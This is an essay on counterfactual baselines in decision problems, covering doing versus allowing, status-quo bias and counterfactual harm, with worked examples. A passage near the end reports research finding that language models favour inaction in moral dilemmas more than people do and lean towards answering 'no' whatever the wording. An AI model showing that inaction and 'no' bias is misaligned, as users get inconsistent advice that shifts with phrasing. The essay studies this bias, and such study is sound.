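# Counterfactual Baselines in Decision Problems: What, If Anything, Makes Inaction Special

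## What a baseline is and when it matters

A counterfactual baseline is the outcome or state of the world with which someone compares an actual or proposed outcome. A court assessing damages compares the claimant's position with the one the claimant would have held without the wrong. Someone evaluating a charity asks how many patients would have recovered without the programme. Economists who model bargaining ask what each side gets if talks fail, and some researchers penalise an AI system for changes to its surroundings that would not have happened if the system had stayed off. All of them have to choose an alternative for comparison, and very often they choose one in which somebody does nothing. A related term is "default", which means what one assumes would happen without the act being assessed. The baseline is often the default, but it doesn't have to be. For example, one may compare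 today's forest with last year's without believing that last year's forest would have survived if left alone.

It is unclear whether doing nothing deserves this place. The question came up in an online exchange that began in February 2010, about how an agent should answer blackmail. The participants needed to distinguish hurting another party from merely declining to benefit it. One thought the baseline was obviously the outcome in which each party goes about its own business without trying to influence, threaten or cooperate with the other. Another questioned the notions of both inaction and a baseline. This participant granted that the outcome feels like a baseline, given the special place of inaction in human decisions, but could not see what distinguishes it from all the other counterfactuals in a formal decision problem.

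The sceptic also had a weaker complaint. One can make the proposal precise in a special case by working out how one agent would behave if the other disappeared, but the sceptic asked why we should measure the real world against a hypothetical one. The proposer replied that being counterfactual does not disqualify a baseline. That seems right, since anyone making a choice must consider options she will reject, and those never become real either. But the proposer then admitted that only intuition favoured this counterfactual over the others, so the proposal still needs an argument for choosing it.

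### What a decision problem contains

The *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the field, sets out the most common way to formalise a decision. The decision maker has a set of acts available now. The world is in one of several states, and she does not know which. Each act leads, in each state, to an outcome, and the model needs to list only those states that affect her preference among the acts. To this the standard theory adds a probability p(s) for each state s and a utility u, a number for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an act a is the average of its utilities, with the probabilities as weights:

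EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a produces in state s. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility.

The same introduction uses the example of fire insurance that costs $100 on a house worth $100,000. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the policy would repay the whole loss and that utility equals money. A homeowner who insures is down $100 whether or not the house burns. If the probability of a fire is p, a homeowner who doesn't insure has an expected loss of 100,000p dollars. Insurance is the better choice exactly when p exceeds one in a thousand.

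Going without insurance takes no action if the owner has to buy a policy, but it takes a telephone call if the policy renews every January unless the owner cancels. If the effort of the call is negligible, the model is the same in both cases, with the same outcomes, the same p and the same threshold. The model contains only acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities, so someone who sees only the model cannot tell which act amounts to doing nothing. A modeller can add a label, and many models of AI systems include a "noop", an action that the modeller marks as doing nothing. This label is an addition to the model and needs a justification from outside the decision problem (the next section looks at several).

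Inaction still feels special, and Ritov and Baron investigated why in *Status-quo and omission biases*. People who prefer to "leave things as they are" might be attached to the existing state of affairs, or they might be reluctant to act, and in most everyday choices the two go together. Ritov and Baron separated them with scenarios in which things change unless somebody acts. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by an action, whether or not the action had preserved the status quo. The preference for the status quo did not appear in a matching task, which required no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that the bias towards the status quo is at least partly a bias towards omissions.

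This is a useful warning for choosing a baseline, because "leaving things alone" can refer to an earlier state of the world or to an idle agent, and these are different comparisons. *The psychology of doing nothing*, a review of research on how people avoid decisions, also treats status quo bias and omission bias as separate effects. Its model explains them partly by anticipated regret and the difficulty of selecting an option. These are reasons why people favour inaction, but they don't oblige anyone to make it the zero point of a formal comparison. If someone will regret acting, the modeller can include that regret in the utility of the outcome. Inaction then scores better without having any special status.

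### Ann, Ben and the candidates

The example used from here on involves two neighbours, Ann and Ben. Ann draws water from Ben's well. She can idle, help Ben or harm him. Either can pay the other, so the payoffs can be read as sums of money.

| What Ann does | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps | -1 | 5 | 4 |
| Harms | -1 | -6 | -7 |

If Ann did not exist, Ben would have 1, because she uses some of his water even when idle. If Ben did not exist, Ann would have 0. Ann's idleness and Ann's absence are therefore baselines that differ by 1 unit for Ben.

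The gap of 1 comes from an assumption about the well. An example could easily leave that assumption out, but real cases without something like it are hard to find. A parked car takes up a space, and a firm that has stopped trading may still hold a lease that a competitor wants.

There are more candidates than these. For Ben's payoff the main ones are:

- An earlier state: what Ben had on the morning before Ann made her choice. The payoffs above leave this number open.
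- Ann present but idle: she lives next door, draws her water and does nothing else, and Ben has 0.
- Ann absent: she never moved in, and Ben has 1.
- Ann's expected behaviour: she has never helped, nobody thinks she will start, and so Ben can count on 0. Had she helped every year so far, the figure would be 5.
- Ann's required behaviour: she has signed a contract to help, and Ben is owed the 5 that her help would bring.

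The last two entries depend on facts about habits and contracts that are not in the payoff table. They can also both apply and conflict, as when Ann has signed the contract but everyone knows she ignores contracts.

Anyone who uses an absence baseline also has to settle what, if anything, would take the absent person's place. This depends on facts about the world, not just on the meaning of "absent". "If Ann did not exist" could mean that her house stands empty, or that another family lives there and uses the same well. The figure of 1 for Ben assumes an empty house. If another family lived there, he might have 0.

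The choice among these candidate baselines can reverse the verdict on an act. The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* repeats a case from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. An eager bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics out of the way and performs CPR himself. Compared with the patient's untreated condition when the bystander arrived, the CPR may save a life. But had the bystander stayed at home, the paramedics would have treated the patient, probably with more skill. Compared with that outcome, the CPR adds nothing and may well do harm. The essay makes a milder version of the point about medical careers. Doctors save lives, but one more doctor arguably has little counterfactual value.

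### A fixed baseline leaves the best choice alone

With so many candidates one might expect the choice of baseline to affect every decision. For the basic problem of picking the best act it has no effect at all. Let b be any fixed number, and score each act by how far its expected utility exceeds b. For any two acts a and a′,

EU(a) − b ≥ EU(a′) − b exactly when EU(a) ≥ EU(a′)

because b appears on both sides and cancels. The act that was best before the subtraction is best after it. The distances between acts stay the same as well.

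Suppose Ann wants the largest total for herself and Ben. The totals are 4 for helping, 0 for idling and -7 for harming. If she measures from the idle total, the scores are the same as the totals. Without Ann the total would be 1, all of it Ben's, and measured from there the scores are 3, -1 and -8. Idling is now a small loss instead of neutral, but it still ranks second, 4 below helping.

The baseline need not even be a single number. It may differ from state to state, so that an insured homeowner compares herself with the uninsured version of herself, who is ruined if there is a fire and $100 better off if there isn't. Write b(s) for the baseline in state s. The average difference is

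Σ p(s) · [u(a, s) − b(s)] = EU(a) − Σ p(s) · b(s)

and the term on the far right does not contain a, so it again comes off every act alike. The result does depend on the act leaving the probabilities of the states as they were. If smoking in bed makes the fire more likely, the average of the baseline moves with the act and no longer cancels.

The sceptic of 2010 was right about the plain problem, in which an agent wants only the best outcome. She does not need a baseline, but adopting one does no harm.

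### Where the baseline does matter

The baseline cancels out only if it is simply subtracted, its value stays fixed, there is a single chooser, and the set of options does not depend on it. Many uses of baselines fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

When only losses count, evaluating an outcome takes more than subtracting the baseline. Suppose Ann scores each option by taking her own payoff and subtracting twice any loss to Ben, where his loss is the amount by which he falls short of the baseline, or zero if he doesn't. The baseline's position matters a good deal here because Ben's loss is a nonlinear function of his payoff, sloped below the baseline and flat above it.

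| What Ann does | Score, Ben's baseline 0 (Ann idle) | Score, Ben's baseline 1 (Ann absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0 | -2 |
| Helps | -1 | -1 |
| Harms | -13 | -15 |

Ann does best to stay idle when the baseline is her idleness, but she does better to help when the baseline is her absence, because idling then leaves Ben 1 unit below it and loses her 2 points. Moving the baseline by a single unit has changed her choice. If the rule had counted Ben's gains at the same rate as his losses, helping would have won by 9 points under both baselines. Most measures of harm, and many penalties for side effects, also count changes above and below the baseline at different rates, which is why researchers in both fields argue so much about which baseline to use.

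A baseline can also depend on the agent's own earlier actions. Suppose the situation repeats for two weeks with the same payoffs each week, and Ann's score is the sum of her own payoffs and Ben's improvement each week over the week before, with Ben starting from 0. This rule has no bend and only subtracts the baseline. Ben's first-week payoff is added as an improvement, then subtracted as the second week's baseline, so it cancels. Ann's score is therefore her own two payoffs plus Ben's payoff in the second week. If she helps in both weeks, she scores -2 + 5 = 3. If she idles first and then helps, she scores -1 + 5 = 4, the highest score available to her. But by the plain total of all payoffs, helping twice is worth 8 and helping once is worth 4. The rule also gives her 3 points for harming Ben in the first week and helping him in the second, the same as for helping him in both. By the second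 week the baseline is a constant and doesn't affect which action scores best, but Ann's first-week choice sets it, so over the two weeks it cancels whatever her score gained or lost from Ben's first-week payoff.

Baselines matter when several people share in a result and have to divide the gain. Ann's help brings the total for her and Ben to 4, and helping is the pair's best option whatever the baseline. But their gain is 4 if the baseline is Ann sitting idle, and 3 if it is what each would have in a world without the other, which is 1 for Ben and 0 for Ann. Ann bears the cost of helping and Ben gets the benefit, so any deal will probably include a payment from Ben. Rules for setting such payments, of which the Shapley value is the best known, need figures for what each party could have without the other.

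Finally, a baseline may settle what is permitted. Suppose Ann does whatever is best for herself, provided she doesn't leave Ben worse off than the baseline. If the baseline is her own idleness, she may idle or help, and she will idle because helping leaves her 1 worse off. If the baseline is her absence, she may not idle without compensating him, because Ben would then have 0 instead of the 1 he would have had if she were absent. This baseline removes an option, which subtracting a constant could not do. She can still help him, or stay idle and pay him 1 for the water, and either way she loses 1.

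## What could make inaction special

The payoffs alone don't show which of Ann's options counts as inaction, just as with the insurance policy that renews unless the owner cancels it. Suppose she helps Ben by letting water run from her pond onto his field. The water is worth 1 to her and 5 to him.

| Where the water goes | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the pond | 0 | 0 |
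| It runs onto Ben's field | -1 | 5 |

In one story the sluice gate is shut. Ann keeps the water by doing nothing, and opening the gate would be a gift of 5 to Ben. In another story the previous owner left the gate open. Ann lets the water run by doing nothing, and shutting the gate would take 5 away from Ben. Moving the gate takes negligible effort, so the table is the same in both stories, but inaction is the top row in the first and the bottom row in the second.

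Any rule that identifies the inaction row from the payoff table alone must pick the same row for both stories, so it is wrong about one of them, however complicated the rule is. Looking for the row of zeros doesn't help, because a utility scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to both of Ann's payoffs and subtracting 5 from both of Ben's leaves their preferences unchanged but moves the zeros to the bottom row.

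Another argument requires only one story. A coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability, and Ann wins 1 if she guesses correctly. A card on the table has "heads" on its upper side and "tails" on its lower side. She guesses heads by leaving the card alone and tails by turning it over.

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the card | 1 | 0 |
| Turns the card | 0 | 1 |

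If we swap the names of the two acts and also swap the names of the two states, the table stays the same. Let D be the problem, σ the swap, and f(D) the act that a rule picks. If the rule depends only on the formal problem, renaming the acts and states can only rename its choice, so f(σD) = σf(D). Since σD = D, this gives f(D) = σf(D), which no act satisfies because σ turns each act into the other. The rule can return both acts or neither, but it cannot single out leaving the card alone.

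Neither argument implies that inaction is an illusion. Anyone can see which of Ann's options is the idle one by looking at the gate or the card. What follows is that any criterion for inaction has to use facts that the payoffs and probabilities leave out. The candidates below use facts about bodies, agency, costs, starting points and norms, and three cases help to compare them:

- The guard. A warehouse pays a man to make rounds at night. He dozes in his chair and a thief carries off some goods. Had he made his rounds, he would have scared the thief away.
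- Henry in the sealed room. Fine metallic dust hangs in the air. If Henry keeps perfectly still for two minutes, some of it will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills a man called Bill. Any movement will prevent this.
- The two buttons. An operator must press either the left or the right of two identical buttons. The left one costs one stranger 100, the right one costs another stranger 100, and pressing neither is not among her options.

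### Bennett's count of possible movements

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett worked on this problem from the 1960s to the 1990s, asking how making something happen differs from allowing it. He met the difficulty about names in our choice of verbs. We say that a crossing keeper "did not close" the gate, which sounds negative. But Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, imagined a verb "ose", meaning "to not close". We could then say that an accident happened because the keeper osed the gate, which sounds like something he did. Bennett agreed that the word "not" cannot be what separates making from allowing, and looked for a difference that does not depend on wording.

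*Negation and Abstention* (Bennett, 1993) compares two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one, the agent pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the other, the vehicle is already rolling and the agent could stop it with a rock, but doesn't. For each story, Bennett looks for the weakest fact about the agent's conduct that completes a causal explanation of the crash. When the vehicle is already rolling, it is enough that the agent did not put the rock in its way. The fact that he walked away would also complete the explanation, but it includes more than the explanation needs. When the agent pushes the vehicle, no fact about what he didn't do is enough, and the explanation needs the fact that he pushed it.

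On Bennett's test, a fact about an agent's behavior is negative if it is true of nearly all the ways the agent could have moved at that moment, including staying still. So the agent allows an outcome if nearly all of those ways would have led to it, and makes it happen if only a tiny part of them would have. If neither the group that would have led to the outcome nor the group that would not is much larger than the other, the test doesn't settle whether the agent allowed the outcome or made it happen.

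Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, treats two sets of movements as the same size if their descriptions are equally specific. Counting won't work because there are infinitely many movements on each side. His example compares something drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour with something drifting south-west at 7, with the same margins of error for both. We can compare how specific these descriptions are because distance and time have units. Colours have no units, so nobody can say whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

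Few movements would save the rolling vehicle. The rescues can be divided into a few dozen kinds of push or kick that would get the rock into its path. Each kind has a near miss, such as the same kick aimed slightly to one side, which is equally specific but leaves the vehicle rolling. The near misses alone therefore make up as large a share of the possible movements as all the rescues. The vehicle also crashes after every movement that looks nothing like a rescue attempt.

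Bennett's test also separates Ann's two stories, because few of her possible movements would open a shut gate or shut an open one. A payoff table puts all movements with the same result in one row, and Bennett in effect adds back the number of movements in each row.

Henry is the difficult case. Of all the ways he could behave, only keeping still leads to the explosion, so by Bennett's test he makes it happen if he keeps still. Many philosophers have found this unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) describes two cases from Warren Quinn. In the first, Bill dies if Henry keeps still in a sealed room. In the second, a motion detector sets off the explosion, so Bill dies if Henry moves at all. Quinn thought that Henry may keep still in the first case if he must do so to save five other people, but that he may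 not save the five in the second case by waving an arm in front of the detector. Bennett's test classifies the two cases the other way round, counting keeping still as making Bill die and waving as allowing him to die.

Bennett replied that in ordinary life keeping still is nearly always one of many options that change nothing, so people wrongly infer that it always is. He also imagined Henry sweating and straining to stay still because his stillness will lead to an explosion he wants. If Henry succeeds, it does feel as though he made the explosion happen. A better example for Bennett's side is someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest. She can breathe if he moves and will suffocate if he doesn't. If he sits there until she dies, it is hard to say that he only allowed her death. Staying still clearly doesn't guarantee innocence, but it is less clear that the number of available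 movements explains why.

In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample to Bennett's test, an assassin shoots a victim while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done would still have ended in the victim's death, so by Bennett's test he merely allows it, even though he fired the bullet. Bennett suggested that the relevant outcome is a death at that exact moment, but Howard-Snyder adjusted the timing so that the backup shot would kill at the same moment. On this test, whether someone acts or abstains can depend on what other people would have done in his place.

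Even without these cases, Bennett's test would be an awkward source of baselines, because it classifies the relation between someone's conduct and a particular outcome. The same wave of the arm might bring about one thing and allow many others. Bennett pointed out that his distinction does not pick out any one way of behaving, so there is no single idle act to compare the others with. He also did not think the distinction has moral weight. If someone's conduct has led to a disaster, the fact that most of his other possible movements would also have led to it can hardly lessen the blame.

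### Donagan's course of nature

Alan Donagan's criterion does single out one way of behaving. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), he imagined an agent unable to act, while the world, including her own body and mind, went on changing according to the laws of nature. An agent intervenes when she changes that course of nature and abstains when she lets it continue. Donagan also excluded other people's agency from the course of nature. Bennett thought this conflated two questions, and he restated the criterion for a single agent. She allows an outcome if she could have prevented it and it would have happened even if she had not exercised her agency at all.

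The added structure is a counterfactual about what would happen if the agent lost its ability to act. Engineers rely on much the same idea when they define a noop as being switched off for one step. The idea works for Ann's gate, which stays as it is while she is unconscious. It also works for the guard, who lets the theft happen whether he dozes or does a crossword.

A person can keep still without abstaining, however. If Henry sits comfortably in the sealed room, he would also have been still without exercising his agency, so by Donagan's criterion he allows the explosion. But if he has a terrible itch and would have twitched had he not kept himself still, he makes the explosion happen, although an observer would see no difference. Bennett's test gives the same verdict in both cases.

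Involuntary movements also cause trouble for Donagan's criterion. Woollard and colleagues report a case of Bennett's in which an alarm will sound if Henry's hand hits a button, and a spasm is about to jerk his hand onto it. Henry controls the spasm and the alarm stays silent. By Donagan's criterion he has kept it silent, but most people would say that he merely refrained from setting it off. Bennett also reversed the case of the pushed vehicle. The agent feels a spasm coming that will make his body shove the vehicle, and he chooses not to suppress it. By Donagan's criterion he only allows the vehicle to roll, but few people would be comfortable saying so.

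Bennett concluded that he and Donagan were each partly right. People apply the idea of allowing with confidence only when both criteria favour it. In most situations both do, because something that would have happened without a person's agency would usually also have happened under all but a few of the things she could have done. The criteria disagree only in unusual cases, such as the examples with spasms and dust. Their usual agreement seems a good explanation of why inaction looks like one simple thing.

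Other writers have tried using the agent's absence as the baseline instead of her loss of agency. Shelly Kagan's counterexample, again from the encyclopedia entry, is a king who refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother, who then starves. Had the king never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Under an absence test, the king therefore killed his brother, though in fact he only let him die.

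In Ann's case, the baseline depends on how long she is assumed to lose her agency. Even when "idle", she deliberately draws 1 unit of water that Ben would otherwise have. If she loses her agency only for the minute in which she might have moved the sluice gate, the well is unaffected and Ben's baseline is 0. If she loses it for the whole season, she draws no water and he has 1, as he would if she had never moved in. Bennett took the relevant interval to be the time between the conduct and its outcome. That is sensible for one push of a vehicle, but when an agent acts every day for a year, someone has to choose the interval. The longer it is, the less "doing nothing" resembles ordinary idleness and the more easily it can lead to disaster, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

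Donagan's criterion is also hard to apply to acts that remove an obstacle. A doctor who switches off a respirator does something, but many people describe it as letting the patient die. *Allowing and the Failure to Act* (2024) defends Donagan's thesis against such cases by arguing that every allowing is at bottom a failure to act, and that the respirator case stops looking like a counterexample once we understand the independent course of events in relation to the agent's own actions. This makes sense if the same doctor has been keeping the patient alive, but it is harder to say of a stranger who pulls the plug.

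### The option that costs least

Perhaps doing nothing is whatever takes the least effort or uses the least of the resources one controls. Refraining from something is usually easier than doing it. Bennett noted that someone might have failed to close a gate because he was giving a lecture, because the gate was heavy enough to hurt him, or because he would have had to sprint. Someone who opened a gate is unlikely to have similar excuses for not leaving it shut.

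The criterion adds a measure of how much of some resource each act uses, and that resource can't be one the payoffs already count. Suppose the resource is water. Keeping it in the pond then uses the least in both of Ann's stories, so shutting an open gate counts as doing nothing. The criterion picks the same row both times because the table is the same, as the argument about the two stories predicts. Muscular effort works better, because leaving the gate alone takes the least effort in both stories as long as moving it takes any.

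But the muscular effort criterion gives strange results in other cases. Woollard and colleagues describe someone in a light vehicle with failed brakes who holds tight to a tree to keep the vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. Letting go would take much less effort, yet they offer the case as one in which it is physically difficult to avoid killing. For Henry, staying still takes the least effort if he is relaxed, but moving does if he itches. Bennett considered using difficulty instead of specificity to measure his space of movements, but said he could not get it to work.

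It is also not obvious how to add different kinds of loss together. The guard avoids some walking by dozing, but he may lose some of his employer's goodwill. An economist could convert both into money, but the price of goodwill depends on what the employer expects of the guard, which is not a fact about effort.

### The status quo in choice theory

In some formal economic theories, an option has a special position because the chooser already holds it. One example is Truman Bewley's theory of decisions under uncertainty, first circulated in 1986. His decision maker has a set of probability distributions over states of the world, rather than a single one, and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Many pairs of options are then incomparable. Bewley's inertia assumption is that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers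 an alternative in this sense.

The fire insurance from the previous section costs $100 and is worth buying if the probability of a fire is above one in a thousand. Suppose the homeowner knows only that the probability is between one in two thousand and one in five hundred. Her expected loss without insurance is then between $50 and $200, so neither insuring nor going without is better across the whole range. She keeps a policy if she already has one, and otherwise doesn't buy one.

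Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok (2005), in *Rational Choice with Status Quo Bias*, make the status quo part of the choice problem. A problem is a pair (S, x), where S is the set of options and x is the one the chooser starts with, though they also allow problems with no status quo. Their axioms imply a chooser who judges options by several criteria. She keeps x whenever each alternative is worse than x on at least one criterion. If some alternatives are no worse than x on any criterion, she takes the best of them overall.

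Suppose Ann has two criteria, her own payoff and Ben's. Idling gives (0, 0), helping gives (-1, 5) and harming gives (-1, -6). If she starts from idling, she stays there, because helping is worse for her and harming is worse for both. If she starts from helping, she continues, because idling and harming are both worse for Ben. If there is no status quo and she ranks the options by their totals, she helps. Her options and tastes are the same in all three cases, but her behaviour depends on the status quo.

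These are good theories of how a starting point affects choice, but the modeller has to supply the starting point, x, along with the options. The mathematics would work equally well if x were the most active option in the set.

It is also often unclear what x should be. The guard is dozing and the goods are in the warehouse, so the status quo might be that he goes on dozing, or that the goods stay there, which would require him to get up. Ritov and Baron's experiments distinguished preserving a state of affairs from remaining passive, and the same distinction applies here. Henry likewise preserves his own posture if he keeps still, but he has to move to preserve Bill.

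### What is normal

Another idea is to treat whatever normally happens as the default. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock developed this idea for causation in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015) by adding to a causal model an ordering of possible worlds from more to less normal. Roughly, an event counts as a cause only if the alternative in which it would have made the difference is at least as normal as what actually happened. This explains why people blame a dead garden on the gardener who didn't water it and not on the King, who didn't either. Gardeners normally water gardens and kings don't, so only the gardener's failure to water it counts as a cause.

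For Halpern and Hitchcock, normality covers what is statistically frequent, what laws, morals and conventions require, and how a thing is supposed to function. On this account, inaction has no general priority. The guard's default is to make his rounds, because that is his job, and his nap departs from it. This fits how an employer would talk about the theft.

But suppose he has always slept through most nights. His sleep is then statistically normal but abnormal under his contract. The modeller can leave the two worlds incomparable in the ordering or decide which kind of norm matters more, but neither the model nor the payoffs determine that choice. The same difficulty arises with threats, where the default may be what people expect of one another.

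Bennett would have rejected this approach. He noticed that whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was their job, and he wanted to keep such judgements out of his distinction. If the distinction is to help us decide who acted wrongly, it shouldn't depend on our having already decided. People seem less careful about this in ordinary usage. Cushman and colleagues (2008), whose experiments Woollard and colleagues summarise, concluded that people's moral judgement of behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing.

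This circularity is harmless in some uses. A court that takes a contract as given can measure a loss against what the contract required, without any theory of inaction. But the circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the baseline to justify the norm.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows which behaviour counts as doing nothing, or as allowing the outcome, under each proposal.

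| Criterion | Structure it adds | Guard | Henry | Two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett | A measure on possible movements | Dozing allows the theft | Keeping still makes the explosion happen | No answer |
| Donagan | What happens without the agent's agency | Dozing allows the theft | Keeping still allows it if he is relaxed, makes it happen if he resists an itch | Neither button is idle |
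| Least effort | A cost for each act | Dozing | Keeping still if relaxed, moving if he itches | A tie |
| Status quo | A marked starting point | Dozing or making rounds, depending on what has to stay the same | Keeping still or moving, for the same reason | None |
| Normality | A ranking of possible worlds | Making rounds by contract, dozing if he usually does | Moving, since people rarely keep perfectly still | None, unless there is a rule or habit |

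No criterion picks out one of the two button presses as inaction, as one would expect from their symmetry. But Donagan's criterion still provides a baseline. If the operator fainted, she would press neither button and neither stranger would lose anything. Relative to that baseline, each of her options makes one stranger lose 100. A baseline can therefore be an outcome the agent can't bring about, which is acceptable to someone who needs only a standard of comparison but not to someone who needs a safe act for the agent to fall back on. And if the operator would faint forwards onto the left button, pressing it counts as the course of nature, which seems a poor reason to treat its victim differently.

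None of the criteria is best in general. Donagan's looks the most useful for building a baseline, because it yields one definite outcome and requires no moral input. Its drawback is that it depends on twitches and on the interval over which the agent loses her power to act.

### Whether the bias towards inaction is evidence

People do treat inaction as special. Before their experiments with changing states of affairs, Ritov and Baron ran one about vaccination (1990). Subjects imagined a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. They gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine they would accept for their child. Vaccination makes the child safer at any risk below 10 in 10,000, but most subjects set a limit well below 9. A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples from studies of omission bias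 and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions.

A related experiment changed the baseline without changing who acts. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by only 22% when the same result was described as 400 deaths. Woollard and colleagues report that some critics take this as a reason to distrust intuitions about doing and allowing. Frances Kamm has answered that the correct baseline for that distinction is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, which doesn't depend on the description. Camilla Colombo objects, rightly, it seems, that Kamm's confidence presupposes a particular account of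 the distinction. Bennett and Donagan disagree about what "did not intervene" means.

Language models lean towards inaction too. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with human subjects. Their first study, which the preprint describes, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When following a rule conflicted with getting a better overall result, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, repeated this finding and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this tendency would advise against reporting a colleague if asked whether to report her, but would in effect advise reporting her if asked whether to keep silent.

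In a third study, 491 people and the models judged everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on the forum site Reddit. The models again showed both biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants did not, so the human preference for omissions may depend a good deal on the kind of dilemma. A fourth study compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use as a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from this training. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and later ones may behave differently.

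Comparisons of this kind are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral answers when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A sound criterion for inaction should not depend on what the options are called. Cheung and colleagues did vary the wording on purpose, which is how they found the preference for "no".

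None of this supports one criterion over the others. In the vaccination experiment, vaccinating takes a specific movement, an exercise of agency and some effort, and the child starts out unvaccinated. Bennett's test, Donagan's test, least effort and the status quo all count not vaccinating as inaction, so the subjects' reluctance to vaccinate can't show which criterion they were following. Cases in which the criteria give different results, such as Henry with and without his itch, would be better evidence, but even they would show only which concept people use. Someone designing a penalty or dividing a profit needs to know which baseline serves the purpose, and could have good reason to choose one that nobody finds intuitive.

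The bias also does not refute a criterion that treats inaction as special. Calling a preference for omissions a bias assumes that only outcomes should count. That assumption is reasonable for a parent who wants her child to live and must choose between two risks of death. But someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and calling her refusal an error assumes without argument that she is wrong.

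The preference for inaction may also be a rule of thumb that usually works. Bennett thought that the difference between making and allowing is often a sign of other facts that matter. If someone merely failed to prevent a bad outcome, it is more likely that she could not easily have prevented it, or had no way of knowing that she could. Once these facts are known, he argued, it is irrelevant whether she made the outcome happen or allowed it. A model that already includes the difficulty of each act and the agent's knowledge would count them twice if it also gave inaction a bonus.

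## Harm measured against a default action

Many philosophers define harm by comparison with a baseline. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur.

The words "without it" don't specify what the agent would have done instead. Suppose Ann idles and Ben gets 0. The closest possible world where she doesn't idle is presumably the one where she takes her second choice. Her idling then harmed Ben by 5 if her second choice was to help him, but benefited him by 6 if it was to harm him. Ben gets the same payoff in both cases, and it seems odd that a spiteful Ann should get credit for idling.

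Naming the alternative avoids this. The table gives the harm to Ben, measured as how far his payoff falls below each baseline.

| What Ann does | Baseline 0 (Ann idle) | Baseline 1 (Ann absent) | Baseline 5 (Ann helps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that the account conflicts with the moral and prudential importance of harm, and that making harm relative to a context or a contrast doesn't help. But anyone who wants to calculate harm still has to name an alternative to compare the action with.

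### The default action in a causal model

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. In the simplest case, a doctor takes an action a in a context x, such as the patient's medical history, and an outcome y follows. The noise term stands for everything else about the patient that affects the outcome. Once the noise is fixed, the equations determine the outcome of every action, including those the doctor didn't take.

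To find the harm of an action after the fact, one first works out which values of the noise fit what happened, and how probable each is. One then keeps those values, replaces the action with a default action ā, and lets the equations produce the outcome Y_ā that the same patient would have had. The harm is the average shortfall in the patient's utility U, counting only cases in which the default would have been better:

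h(a, x, y) = E[ max{0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y ]

The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes. Expected benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Every difference in utility between the two outcomes is a benefit, a harm or zero, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals EU(a) − EU(ā). Like any fixed baseline, EU(ā) is the same for every action being compared, so the default doesn't affect their ranking unless harm is given extra weight, for instance by maximising U − λh with λ above zero.

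Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but the model distinguishes the treatments using three independent patient traits. Half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2.

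Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies under treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so she would have died without treatment, and the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills some robust patients, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It also saves more of the patients who would have died untreated (40% of all patients, against 30% for treatment 1), so the two survival rates are equal.

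The same traits give the expected harm under other defaults:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one. Treatment 1 fails the 20% of patients who are resistant and not robust, and treatment 2 would have saved the four fifths of them who have no allergy. A harm-averse doctor chooses treatment 1 if she compares with no treatment, but she might choose treatment 2 in a hospital where it is standard.

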